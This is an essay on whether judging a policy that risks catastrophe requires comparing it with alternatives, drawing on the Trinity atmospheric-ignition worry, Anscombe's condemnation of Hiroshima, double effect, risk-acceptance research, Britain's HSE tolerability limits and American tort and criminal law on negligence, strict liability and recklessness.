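# Does judging a policy that risks catastrophe require comparing it with the alternatives?

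## Killing and endangering: the distinction as it stood after 1945

People who make policy can wrong others by setting out to kill them. They can also wrong them by exposing them to a chance of death in the course of doing something else. Moral philosophers, theologians and lawyers have long treated these as different wrongs. Many of them hold that setting out to kill the innocent is wrong whatever else one might have done, while the danger of an otherwise decent policy seems to call for a look at the alternatives. Whether it really does is a question that nuclear weapons made urgent. The same question came up in the regulation of dangerous industries, in the quarrel over nuclear deterrence and, since 2023, in the argument about companies that train and deploy AI models which they themselves consider dangerous. (Training is the process that produces a model; deployment is putting the model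 to use, inside the company or outside it.)

In the summer of 1945 the United States both endangered people and killed them within a month. On July 16 scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. Some of them had earlier feared that such an explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. Three weeks later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days after that it dropped another on Nagasaki. The two bombs killed at least 150,000 people, according to the science writer Philip Ball in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The bombs were meant to make Japan surrender partly by killing the people of a city.

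### Would the air burn?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist who later pushed for the hydrogen bomb, raised the worry with a small group of colleagues at Berkeley that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release a great deal of energy. The bomb would make the air around it extremely hot, and if energy from fusing nitrogen heated the next layer of air until its nitrogen fused too, the reaction would spread. Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan later printed in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller then gave the question to Emil Konopinski, who was better at calculations.

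The argument that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up in 1946 compares, at each temperature, how fast a newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy. The fire can spread only if the gain is greater. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and because air is transparent the radiation escapes instead of keeping the region hot. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, and the three physicists took the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. The losses still exceeded the gains. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, which they found disquieting, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their answer that only bombs far greater than those then under consideration could heat the air so much.

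They added that some less simple way of burning remained a distant possibility, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked experiments to support it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes this conclusion as evidence that those in charge of Trinity went ahead without knowing that the air could not ignite.

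The paper dates from the year after the test, so it cannot show by itself what anyone believed on the morning of July 16. It records a doubt that still seemed worth stating after the atmosphere had survived five nuclear explosions. Teller gave a better hint in October 1945, when he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists then had to extrapolate further from what they knew. But he was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for the contrast. Bethe, however, told Horgan that he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite and had worried only that the bomb would fizzle. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history of the test by a Los Alamos historian, likewise says that Bethe and Konopinski demonstrated that ignition could not happen. Fermi did take bets on the end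 of the world in the last hours, but as a joke to calm people's nerves.

Bethe's certainty and the paper's caution can be reconciled. Let *p* be the chance that the argument is flawed, and *q* the chance that the air ignites if it is. If a sound argument rules out ignition, the total risk is *p* × *q*. Bethe in effect put *p* at zero, and few people were better placed to do so. An outsider who put both *p* and *q* at one in a thousand would get a total risk of one in a million without disputing any of the physics. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the best-known number in the story is also suspect, because its author may have invented it.

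### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, heard of the danger from J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the result was slightly under that limit.

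No such calculation is known. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent reports that the 1946 paper contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe, through an intermediary, where the figure came from. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up on the spot, and said it was far too large. Horgan's retelling gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

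It is disputed whether Compton named a limit at all. Kent thinks he did, because Compton had every reason to correct Buck if she had misreported him and apparently never tried. But Compton died in 1962, so he had only a few years to do so. Bethe held that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Ball, writing in Nautilus, even wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The figure is therefore worthless as a measurement of the danger. It is also thin evidence that anyone at the Manhattan Project worked to an agreed limit, because it comes from a single magazine article published fourteen years after the event.

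The three-in-a-million figure is still worth taking seriously as an opinion. Kent argues that if Compton said it, he presumably believed that a real three-in-a-million chance of ending the world was roughly the most that was acceptable, given what the war was about. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, far fewer than died at Hiroshima. This calculation leaves out future generations and treats the end of humanity as a large number of separate deaths. Compton may have felt this himself, since in the same article Buck has him say that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken strictly, that statement rules out any chance at all, so it conflicts with a limit of three in a million.

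### Hiroshima and the charge of murder

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought the bombing of Hiroshima could be judged without weighing the deaths it caused against those it may have prevented. In 1956 the University of Oxford, where she taught, proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, who was president when the United States dropped the atomic bombs. She opposed the degree publicly, lost, and explained her opposition in the pamphlet "Mr Truman's Degree".

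She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder. The bombs killed inhabitants of two cities as a means, because the Allies sought Japan's surrender through that destruction. She concluded that the bombings were murder and that a university should not honour the man responsible for them. By "innocent" she meant people who are not doing harm, rather than people who are blameless, so a soldier becomes innocent in her sense once he surrenders.

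She conceded that, given the situation in August 1945, the bombs had probably saved a great many lives, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded. Her complaint was that the Allies had created that situation by insisting on unconditional surrender. Without that demand, invasion would not have been the alternative to the bombs. Jeff McMahan, another moral philosopher, makes the same point in a footnote to *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985), an article on nuclear deterrence. He writes that the claim that the bombs saved perhaps half a million lives takes for granted an aim the United States had no right to pursue.

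Anscombe made this point only to answer people who argued from numbers, and her own case did not depend on comparing the alternatives. She would have called the bombing murder even if the only choice had been between the bomb and the invasion. She asked those who would weigh the numbers whether they would boil one baby to save a thousand people from some frightful disaster, or to save a million if a thousand was not enough.

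In "War and Murder" (1961), Anscombe argued that there must be a limit to weighing evils, because the prohibition on murder makes sense only if what a person does counts differently from what they fail to prevent. Suppose I am as answerable for the foreseen consequences of refusing to act as for what I do. Then, if an innocent person will die unless I commit a wicked act, I become his murderer by refusing. No prohibition could survive that, because all anyone could do is weigh one evil against another.

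Philosophers call a moral rule of this form a constraint, meaning that it forbids an act even when the act would have the better outcome. Anscombe's constraint is absolute, so nothing overrides it. Others accept a constraint that can be overridden if the stakes are high enough. McMahan (1991), in *War and Peace*, attributes such a view to Michael Walzer, for whom attacking the innocent is normally wrong but may become permissible when holding back would have considerably worse consequences. Anyone who agrees with Walzer has to examine the alternatives even in a case of deliberate killing. Whether judging a policy requires a comparison is therefore a separate question from whether the policy aims at death, although Anscombe answered them together.

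McMahan also sets out the case that a consequentialist, who holds that only outcomes matter, would make against any such constraint. Killing is wrong because of what the victim loses, and someone killed by a stray bomb loses as much as someone the bomber was trying to hit. A rule that separates the two is based on the killer's relation to the death rather than on the victim's loss. The defender can answer that everybody already thinks this way about terrorism. A lawful attack may foreseeably kill as many innocent people as a terrorist does, but the terrorist is trying to kill them. This answer has some force, but as McMahan points out, the consequentialist can accept that the two are on a par and conclude instead that ordinary acts of war are as bad as people take terrorism to be.

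### Double effect

Anscombe was no pacifist. She thought that a just war was possible, and nobody can fight one without killing some innocent people by the way. Catholic moral theology had a doctrine for this, double effect, according to which a harm that one may never intend may sometimes be a permissible side effect. Its root lies in Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Joseph Mangan, a Jesuit theologian, gave the usual modern wording in 1949. A person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

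1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which he brings about the good one.
4. He has a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Suppose a raid on a munitions factory will also kill people in the houses next to it. Destroying an enemy's munitions is a legitimate act of war, and the pilots would achieve their aim just as well if the houses were empty. The remaining question is whether the factory matters enough. The bombing of Hiroshima is ruled out however important its goal, because the deaths were among the means. Anscombe accepted the doctrine but harshly criticised its abuse. Some Catholic writers had treated intention as a little speech that one makes to oneself, so that a man could do nearly anything while directing his mind to something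 respectable. She replied that if a man chooses killing as his means, he intends it, whatever he tells himself.

Most writing on double effect is about intention, but the demand for a grave enough reason matters more to the question of comparison. In the 1985 article, McMahan states the military version of this demand, which theorists of war call proportionality: the good that an act aims at must outweigh any bad consequences it might cause, allowing for probabilities. Applying this test requires comparison, because the size of the good depends on what would happen without the act. A raid does a great deal of good if it shortens a war by a week, but none if the enemy was going to surrender the next day anyway. Just war theory adds a rule of minimal force, that one may use no more violence than the aim requires, which obliges the commander to look for gentler ways of reaching the same end.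 So a tradition famous for its absolute prohibitions relies on comparison when the deaths are side effects. The comparison can be hard, and McMahan asks how anyone should weigh the lives of so many people against the liberty of so many others.

Trinity meets the conditions on act, intention and means. Nobody wanted the air to burn, and the test would have taught the physicists just as much if ignition had been impossible. Whether the test was justified therefore depends on the reason for it. Carr explains that the uranium bomb was reliable enough to use untested, but enriched uranium was produced too slowly to supply many of them. The plutonium bomb could follow in numbers, but its design was so new that most of the scientists would not send it into combat without a trial, in case it failed and left the enemy with the plutonium. The test therefore made the supply of atomic bombs earlier and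 more certain. Whether that was a good worth any risk to the planet depends on what the bombs were for, and if Anscombe was right about Hiroshima, their use on cities cannot count in the test's favour at all.

### Where the line blurs

A policy with wrongful content is one whose aim or chosen means is to kill people it is wrong to kill. A merely dangerous policy might cause deaths but doesn't aim at them, either as an end or as a means. Even a policy that would probably end human life as a side effect still counts as merely dangerous. The bombing of Hiroshima had wrongful content, while the Trinity test, taken by itself, was merely dangerous. A policy can also contain a conditional intention, which is a settled intention to do something if a certain condition comes about. The philosophers who later argued over nuclear deterrence disagreed about how to classify such policies.

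Deaths that are nearly certain but unintended are hard to place in this division. McMahan considers an army that fires tactical nuclear weapons on a European battlefield, knowing that large numbers of civilians live nearby. A Church of England working party held in *The Church and the Bomb* (1982) that anyone who chooses to fight with such a weapon is aiming at those deaths. Others argue that the deaths were not part of the army's plan, because it would have achieved its aims just as well if, by a miracle, no civilians had been there. If the army intends the deaths, the rule of discrimination, which forbids intentionally killing noncombatants, condemns the weapon outright. If it does not, only the requirement of proportionality could condemn it.

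The miracle test gives the expected result for Hiroshima, since the bombing of an empty city would have given Japan much less reason to surrender. But the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in his Tanner Lectures on *Morality and Consequences*, argued that by the same reasoning even a bomber who attacks civilians to break a nation's morale does not strictly need them dead. He only needs them to seem dead until the war is over, and could be glad if they then revived. Few people will conclude that he does not intend to kill. It is more natural to conclude that the test excuses too much, and that a death can be too close to what someone intends for the two to be meaningfully separated, though nobody has said exactly how close that is.

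Someone may neither want people to die nor care whether they do. Since no one's death is his aim or his means, his policy is by definition merely dangerous, yet what he does can seem as bad as murder. Courts sometimes call it murder when the killer showed extreme indifference to human life. Anscombe makes a similar point in "Mr Truman's Degree". A force that attacks military targets as carefully as it can will certainly kill some innocent people, and that is not murder, but unscrupulousness about the possibilities turns it into murder. Such indifference can hardly be detected from the agent's aims. One looks instead at the precautions he could easily have taken and did not, so a judgement that seems to be about his attitude depends on comparing what he did with his alternatives.

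The people who ran Trinity do not seem to have been indifferent to the risk. They had the possibility of igniting the atmosphere analysed, and they kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready to evacuate the surrounding area if the fallout was bad.

### Compared with what?

A judgement of a policy is non-comparative if it rests only on the policy's own features, and comparative if it depends on how the policy compares with other options. The phrase "other options" can mean two different things, and both appear in the story of Trinity.

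It rained the night before the test. A shot at four in the morning, as planned, would have brought concentrated fallout down on the surrounding country. A postponement would have sent Truman into his talks with Stalin at Potsdam without knowing whether he had a bomb. According to Carr, the leaders rejected both and waited for the storm to pass, although more people would then be awake to see a secret explosion. They fired at half past five. The leaders were comparing the agent's own alternatives, which are the other things the same agent could do, including nothing.

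The decision to build the bomb at all had rested on a different comparison, with what others would do if the builders abstained. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer continued after hearing of the ignition danger because they thought German scientists were pursuing the same weapon. Bethe found the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing" but worked on it because he assumed the Germans would have had the same idea. The fear was reasonable but mistaken, since the German physicists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time and never pursued one with much conviction. It was also out of date by the day of the test, because Germany had surrendered in May.

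A dangerous policy can look almost harmless when judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Suppose that three governments are each ready to carry out the same experiment, which has a three-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one trial will satisfy them all. If any one of them abstained, another would go ahead, so none of them adds any risk, even though the world still faces the three-in-a-million chance.

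Nobody reasons this way about murder. If a second crew had stood ready to bomb Hiroshima, the first crew would still have been responsible for its killings. Anscombe's remark about refusal explains why: a person who refuses to do a wicked thing does not take on the guilt of whoever does it instead. This is much less clear for danger. A person who refuses to run a risk, knowing that someone more careless will run it, has arguably made everyone less safe for the sake of a clean record. Much of the later argument is about whether "someone more careless would have done it" is ever a good excuse for running a risk.

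### Four answers

When a policy only risks a catastrophe, rather than causing one for certain, consequentialists answer that judging it always requires comparing it with the alternatives. On their view, a three-in-a-million chance of disaster is neither acceptable nor unacceptable until one knows the other options. If each of those has a four-in-a-million chance, the policy is the best available. McMahan observes that policy-makers usually reason in a cruder version of this way, counting only consequences for the national interest. The weakness of this approach is that whoever draws up the list of options can decide the result, as the Allies did when they left out a negotiated peace.

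A second answer sets a risk ceiling, a level of risk that may not be exceeded whatever the benefits or alternatives, and allows comparison only below it. Compton's limit, if he ever set one, was a ceiling of this kind. Kent wants people to agree on such limits for dangerous experiments well in advance, with the arguing done by experts who have no stake in the experiment. A ceiling fixed in advance is harder to adjust to suit a project already under way. Trinity provides a small sign of that danger, since the doctors' record of the dose rate at which they would evacuate civilians describes the upper safe limit as "raised". A ceiling also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, including doing nothing. Whoever sets the ceiling must also justify the number, explaining, for example, why it is three in a million rather than three in a billion.

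Others hold that there is a presumption against imposing such a risk, which comparison can override, so the policy's defenders carry the burden of proof. In close cases, this view can lead to a different verdict from comparing outcomes alone. If a policy would on average save 1,100 lives and cause 1,000 deaths, someone who only compares outcomes will approve it, but someone who starts from a presumption will not, because a small advantage does not justify putting other people's lives at stake. McMahan says that the consequences of giving up nuclear deterrence would have to be "very much worse" before they could override the objection to it. He does not say how much worse, so the presumption settles only the easy cases.

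The last answer is that no comparison is needed. Exposing people to a catastrophe of this sort is wrong in itself, as murder is, and the alternatives cannot justify it. Compton's line about Nazi slavery, taken literally, expresses this view, since he names the worst alternative he can think of and says that it makes no difference. The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to it in 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, when he protested that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. The obvious objection is that nobody can live by this view. Häggström reckons that whenever he crosses a street he runs a tiny risk of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, but nobody thinks he should stop crossing streets. So anyone who wants to condemn risks without comparing them with the alternatives still has to say which risks, and condemning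 only those above a certain probability amounts to setting a ceiling.

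## How engineers, regulators and courts came to judge dangerous activities, 1969 to 2001

Anyone who sets a limit on risk has to justify the number. One way is to look at the dangers people already tolerate, an approach the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that societies arrive by trial, error and correction at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, accident records show how much risk the public accepts for a given benefit, and engineers can check a new technology against those records.

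*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes three conclusions from Starr's paper. The first is that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. The second is that they seem to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. The third is that the risk they accept rises with about the third power of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

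Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data and found little support for these results. The third power came partly from the wages of miners, who earn more where the work is more dangerous. Most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary labour, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour for that, the pay for danger rose roughly linearly with the danger. For other voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily, because an earthquake has no benefit to plot. The other three points gave about a sixth power. The fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so the data gave little support for a thousandfold gap between them. Starr had hedged his results, and Otway and Cohen were mainly worried about readers who treated those results as laws of behaviour.

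Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how far national income would fall without it. In one of their corrections, Otway and Cohen showed that one could just as reasonably start from the output of the electricity industry, which gave about $100. Starr's figure already contained a comparison, but with a country that had no electricity. Someone deciding whether to build a nuclear plant is more likely to be choosing between that plant and another kind of power station.

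### Accepting a risk or choosing an option

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, was looking for a general safety goal when it received *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980). They argued that no single number can express the risk a society finds acceptable, because acceptable-risk problems are decision problems, which "require a choice between alternatives". People choose among options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, and the best option may change when the alternatives do.

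Fischhoff and colleagues gave further reasons for distrusting such a number. Any way of choosing between risky options involves value judgements, and people who believe they have found an objective method are likely to overlook the ones they have made. Starr's method was an example of what they called bootstrapping, the use of past decisions as a guide to future ones. They found no method, whether based on precedent, expert judgement or formal calculation, that reliably identified the most acceptable option. They also thought that how a problem is defined, including which options are considered, often determines the answer.

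*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff 1994) later supported the main argument with examples from driving. A driver may accept the extra danger of overtaking a slow car because it saves time. The same driver may put off a journey home until well after the bars have closed, because waiting is only a small inconvenience. These two choices don't establish a level of risk that the driver accepts on every trip.

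In an invented example, a town needs electricity, and its power company can build one of two plants at about the same cost. Plant A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill a hundred people. Plant B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same accident, so the company prefers A. Before work starts, an engineer offers plant C, which costs about the same and has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Over forty years, the chance of the accident would be about 1 in 250 with A and about 1 in 2,500 with C. The offer doesn't change how dangerous plant A is, but a company that still built A would expose the town to ten times the risk of C and gain nothing by it.

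Someone who believes in non-comparative judgement can accept that C is better than A and still deny that A was acceptable merely because it was better than B. If the only plants on offer had yearly accident risks of 1 in 5 and 1 in 10, few people would call the second acceptable just because it was safer. A defender of comparison can reply that the company could also build nothing, and that comparing the plants with that option would probably rule out both without a ceiling on risk. This reply works as long as building nothing is reasonably safe. If building nothing would be even worse than the 1 in 10 plant, the comparative view favours building that plant, and anyone who insists on a ceiling has to explain why the town should suffer the greater harm.

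It also matters when the company makes its choice. If it built plant A five years before anyone had thought of C, the later invention does not show that it acted wrongly. The company now has to decide whether to keep running A, but replacing a finished plant is much more expensive than choosing a different design at the start. Its alternatives are therefore different in the two decisions, even though the plant's risk is the same.

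*Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk* (Jackson and Kunreuther, 1981) argues that fixed thresholds also caused a practical problem. An overheated core is one of the most dangerous emergencies in a pressurised water reactor, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required an extensive emergency cooling system. Once it was satisfied with that system, it left core overheating off the list of accidents it evaluated plants against, in effect treating a small probability as zero. A different type of reactor that would behave better with an overheated core therefore gained no advantage in the evaluation, and nobody at the NRC compared the two types. Separate offices checked separate parts of each plant against their own standards, and the commissioners never saw the alternatives.

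In March 1975 a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama came close enough to causing such an accident that critics thought it refuted the assumption. The NRC demanded better fire protection but kept the assumption. Four years later a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. Jackson and Kunreuther's hypothesis is about regulatory agencies in general, but all their examples come from the NRC, so they do not prove that thresholds always have this effect. They also concede that officials find it very hard to reach a defensible decision without some such rule.

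People can compare the same alternatives and still disagree about which is better. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing ten people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing ten thousand. Each causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year. Many people would prefer the first because they especially want to avoid a great disaster, while others would be indifferent. Jackson and Kunreuther argue that because everyone in the region has to live with the same plant, someone must decide whose preference counts, and that economic analysis cannot determine whose should.

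Fischhoff proposed in 1994 that a technology has an acceptable level of risk if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across everybody, so it can approve a landfill that serves a large area while making its neighbours miserable. Defenders of the method say that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Fischhoff points out that the winners don't have to compensate anyone, and that people who often lose have little reason to trust that their gains will eventually make up for their losses.

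He was equally unhappy with limits on individual risk, because they ignore what the individual gets in return. Such a limit treats a worker who chose cheap housing near the factory the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived.

Taken literally, however, this definition leaves out the comparison with alternatives that changed the verdict on plant A in the 1980 argument. If everyone in the town is better off with A than with no plant, A passes Fischhoff's test both before and after C becomes available. He might answer that people who knew about C would no longer find A's balance acceptable, but then he would need to say which alternatives each person is entitled to demand. He also allows a technology's backers to respond to a failure by improving the terms for the people who lose, or by showing why the technology deserves special treatment. This makes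 the test a presumption of the kind that comparison can override.

### A ceiling with a duty below it

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers arising from work, combined a risk ceiling with a duty to compare. It first published its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988. In a later edition of that document, HSE noted that the approach was spreading to other industries, though not always with the same limits. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) contains the general version, with these guideline figures for the risk of death:

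| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Make the activity safer or give it up, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the ceiling and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable |

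A precaution is reasonably practicable unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test therefore favours safety, because a precaution may be compulsory even when its burden somewhat exceeds its benefit. HSE describes the ceiling on risk as mainly a matter of equity and the weighing below it as mainly a matter of utility.

HSE also proposed that an accident killing fifty or more people at a single industrial site should have an estimated frequency of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Plant B exceeds that limit and plant A does not. If plant C becomes available at a similar cost, the duty to reduce risk requires the company to choose C over A. The comparative view also favours C over A, for the same reason. But if B were the only plant available and a winter without power would kill more people than B was likely to, the comparative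 view would favour building B, whereas HSE would start by ruling it out.

The company could then argue that it has exceptional reasons, most obviously that the alternatives are worse. HSE lets rescuers briefly run an otherwise intolerable risk to save lives, and it remarks that what people can tolerate may differ in peace and war. So ordinary benefits, such as cheaper electricity, cannot justify exceeding the ceiling, but a comparison with the alternatives might when the stakes are extraordinary.

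Alternatives also influenced where HSE set its limits. It based the ceilings on individual risk on the activities that are hardest to control. It took the figure for large accidents from a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. For new housing near a hazardous chemical plant, HSE generally advises against building if a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its ceiling for the public. It explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, while making an existing plant safer may be expensive. Outright bans also depend partly on substitutes. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967, and HSE says the ban should stay because industry has good alternatives, so the effort of controlling the danger would be disproportionate.

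HSE admits that the ceilings "rarely bite" in practice, because most industries are already much safer than the ceilings require. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died in accidents, as did about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Public concern usually forces action on a danger long before it reaches the ceiling, and the everyday pressure on employers comes from good practice and the duty to reduce risk. HSE announced on its site in June 2025 that it was moving the framework onto web pages without changing its principles, while it reviewed its guidelines for inspectors on reasonable practicability.

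A limit on each person's risk is also easy to meet by spreading the danger over more people. An employer could replace workers every few months, so that nobody spent long enough near a hazard to exceed the limit. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who works beside the hazard for forty hours a week.

That device does not help with a danger that would kill everybody at once. A ceiling on each person's risk takes no account of how many people would die together, so Compton's three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would count only as a three-in-a-million chance of death for each individual. By HSE's yearly figures, that is only slightly above the broadly acceptable region and less than a thirtieth of the ceiling for the public. The fifty-death limit would not exclude it either, unless someone extended that limit to far larger death tolls.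 HSE never meant its figures for such a case and warned that the accident limit might not suit even a burst dam.

### What a careful person would have done

Courts usually deal with a danger after it has hurt someone, and the most common question is then whether the defendant was negligent. The best-known formula for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting loss and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

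Suppose that keeping a man aboard the barge costs $1,000 and would eliminate a 1 in 100 chance of a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $2,000, so the owner should pay for the man. If his presence would prevent only a quarter of such accidents, the owner would be spending $1,000 to save $500, and leaving the barge unattended would not be negligent. The comparison is always with something the defendant could have done instead. If plant A had its accident, owners who had known about plant C would have a weak defense, because C was safer and would have cost them almost nothing extra. A court that held them negligent would order them to pay and would also be ruling that they had failed to take reasonable care.

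The law on defective products requires an alternative even more explicitly. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Under section 2(b) of its Restatement (Third) on products liability, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced the foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative, and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Injured people who sue over a design must therefore usually show that a better one was available.

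In *Parish v. ICON Health & Fitness, Inc* (2006), the Iowa Supreme Court considered the case of James Parish, who became quadriplegic in 1999 after he tried a back somersault on his brother's trampoline and landed on his head. Parish sued the manufacturer but conceded that he had no alternative design to offer. He argued that there couldn't be one, because nobody could use a trampoline safely in a backyard without training and supervision.

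He relied on an exception in comment e for designs the drafters called "manifestly unreasonable". These designs are so dangerous and have so little social utility that the manufacturer should be liable even if no reasonable alternative exists. The drafters' example is an exploding cigar that sets fire to a man's beard. A jury might hold the maker liable even if no safer cigar would be as effective as a prank.

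The Iowa Supreme Court decided that trampolines did not belong in this category. About fourteen million people used them, and Parish's data showed that half of one percent of jumpers were injured in 2002. Trampolines caused fewer injuries than basketball or cycling, and they provided exercise, entertainment and therapy for children with cystic fibrosis. The court added that judges should use the exception sparingly. It cited the drafters' finding that a clear majority of courts that had faced the question had refused to hold a product defective merely because it was extremely dangerous. One of the drafters, James Henderson, expected genuine cases to be rare and "probably non-existent".

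The exception does not require a safer design, so it is the closest this body of law comes to condemning a product for its own features. Courts applying it still weigh the danger against what people would lose without the product, and the Iowa judges went further by comparing trampolines with other pastimes. Much also depends on how one describes the product. A squeaking cigar is an alternative to an exploding one if the product is described as a practical joke, but not if it is described as a device that explodes.

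Parish was really objecting to an odd result that the ordinary rule can produce. A company whose product could easily be safer may have to pay damages, while a company whose product is dangerous in every possible version does not. The drafters defend the rule by arguing that legislatures and government agencies are better placed than courts to decide whether people should be able to buy a common but dangerous product. That division of labour is reasonable, but it allows a court to dismiss a claim for lack of an alternative design without deciding whether the product is worth its danger.

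Not all American states have adopted the requirement. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) reports that a plaintiff in Minnesota can make an initial case that a design is defective without proving a feasible alternative. Under an older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a jury can decide that without hearing about any other design. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted this test in favour of weighing risk against utility. Critics found the test too vague, while defenders think it is fairer to injured people.

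### Paying without having done wrong

Under strict liability, defendants have to pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. The rule goes back to the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. In 1868 the House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been careless himself. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which, according to Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, meant unusual or special uses that increase the risk of harm. The judges may also have been thinking of burst dams, a public problem at the time.

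American courts apply a similar rule to what the second Restatement of Torts calls abnormally dangerous activities. The standard example is blasting with explosives. To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges consider, among other things, how great the danger is, whether reasonable care could remove it, and whether the activity suits its location. Alternatives may come up at this stage, because a court can ask why the defendant didn't do the work somewhere less populated. Once the activity qualifies, alternatives no longer affect liability, so a demolition firm has to pay a passer-by injured by a flying stone even if it used the safest known method. If the law treated nuclear plants this way, the owners of plant A would have to pay for its accident whether or not anyone had invented plant C.

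Under strict liability, a firm that is blasting to build a road must pay for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. Having to pay therefore does not show that the firm did anything wrong. No court orders it to stop blasting, and the public may be very glad of the road. One argument for strict liability is fairness, since a firm that creates an unusual danger for its own purposes should not make its neighbours pay for the harm. Another is that a firm that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for safer methods and quieter sites, and may even decide that the work isn't worth doing. Courts seldom examine that last possibility in negligence cases.

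For the same reason, being willing to pay compensation does not make a risk permissible. A firm that blasts beside a full playground acts wrongly even if it has excellent insurance. Compensation also requires a solvent defendant and a living claimant, so the prospect of a lawsuit offers little protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm or kill everyone.

### When taking a risk is a crime

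Unlike strict liability, a criminal conviction for taking a risk expresses blame. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which has influenced the criminal law of many states, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

A court can judge whether a risk is substantial from the probability and the harm. To decide whether the risk is unjustifiable, the court needs to know what the person was trying to do and how else he could have done it. The drafters mentioned a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient, but reasonably believes the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless. If he knew a harmless drug would have worked just as well, the same operation could be a crime.

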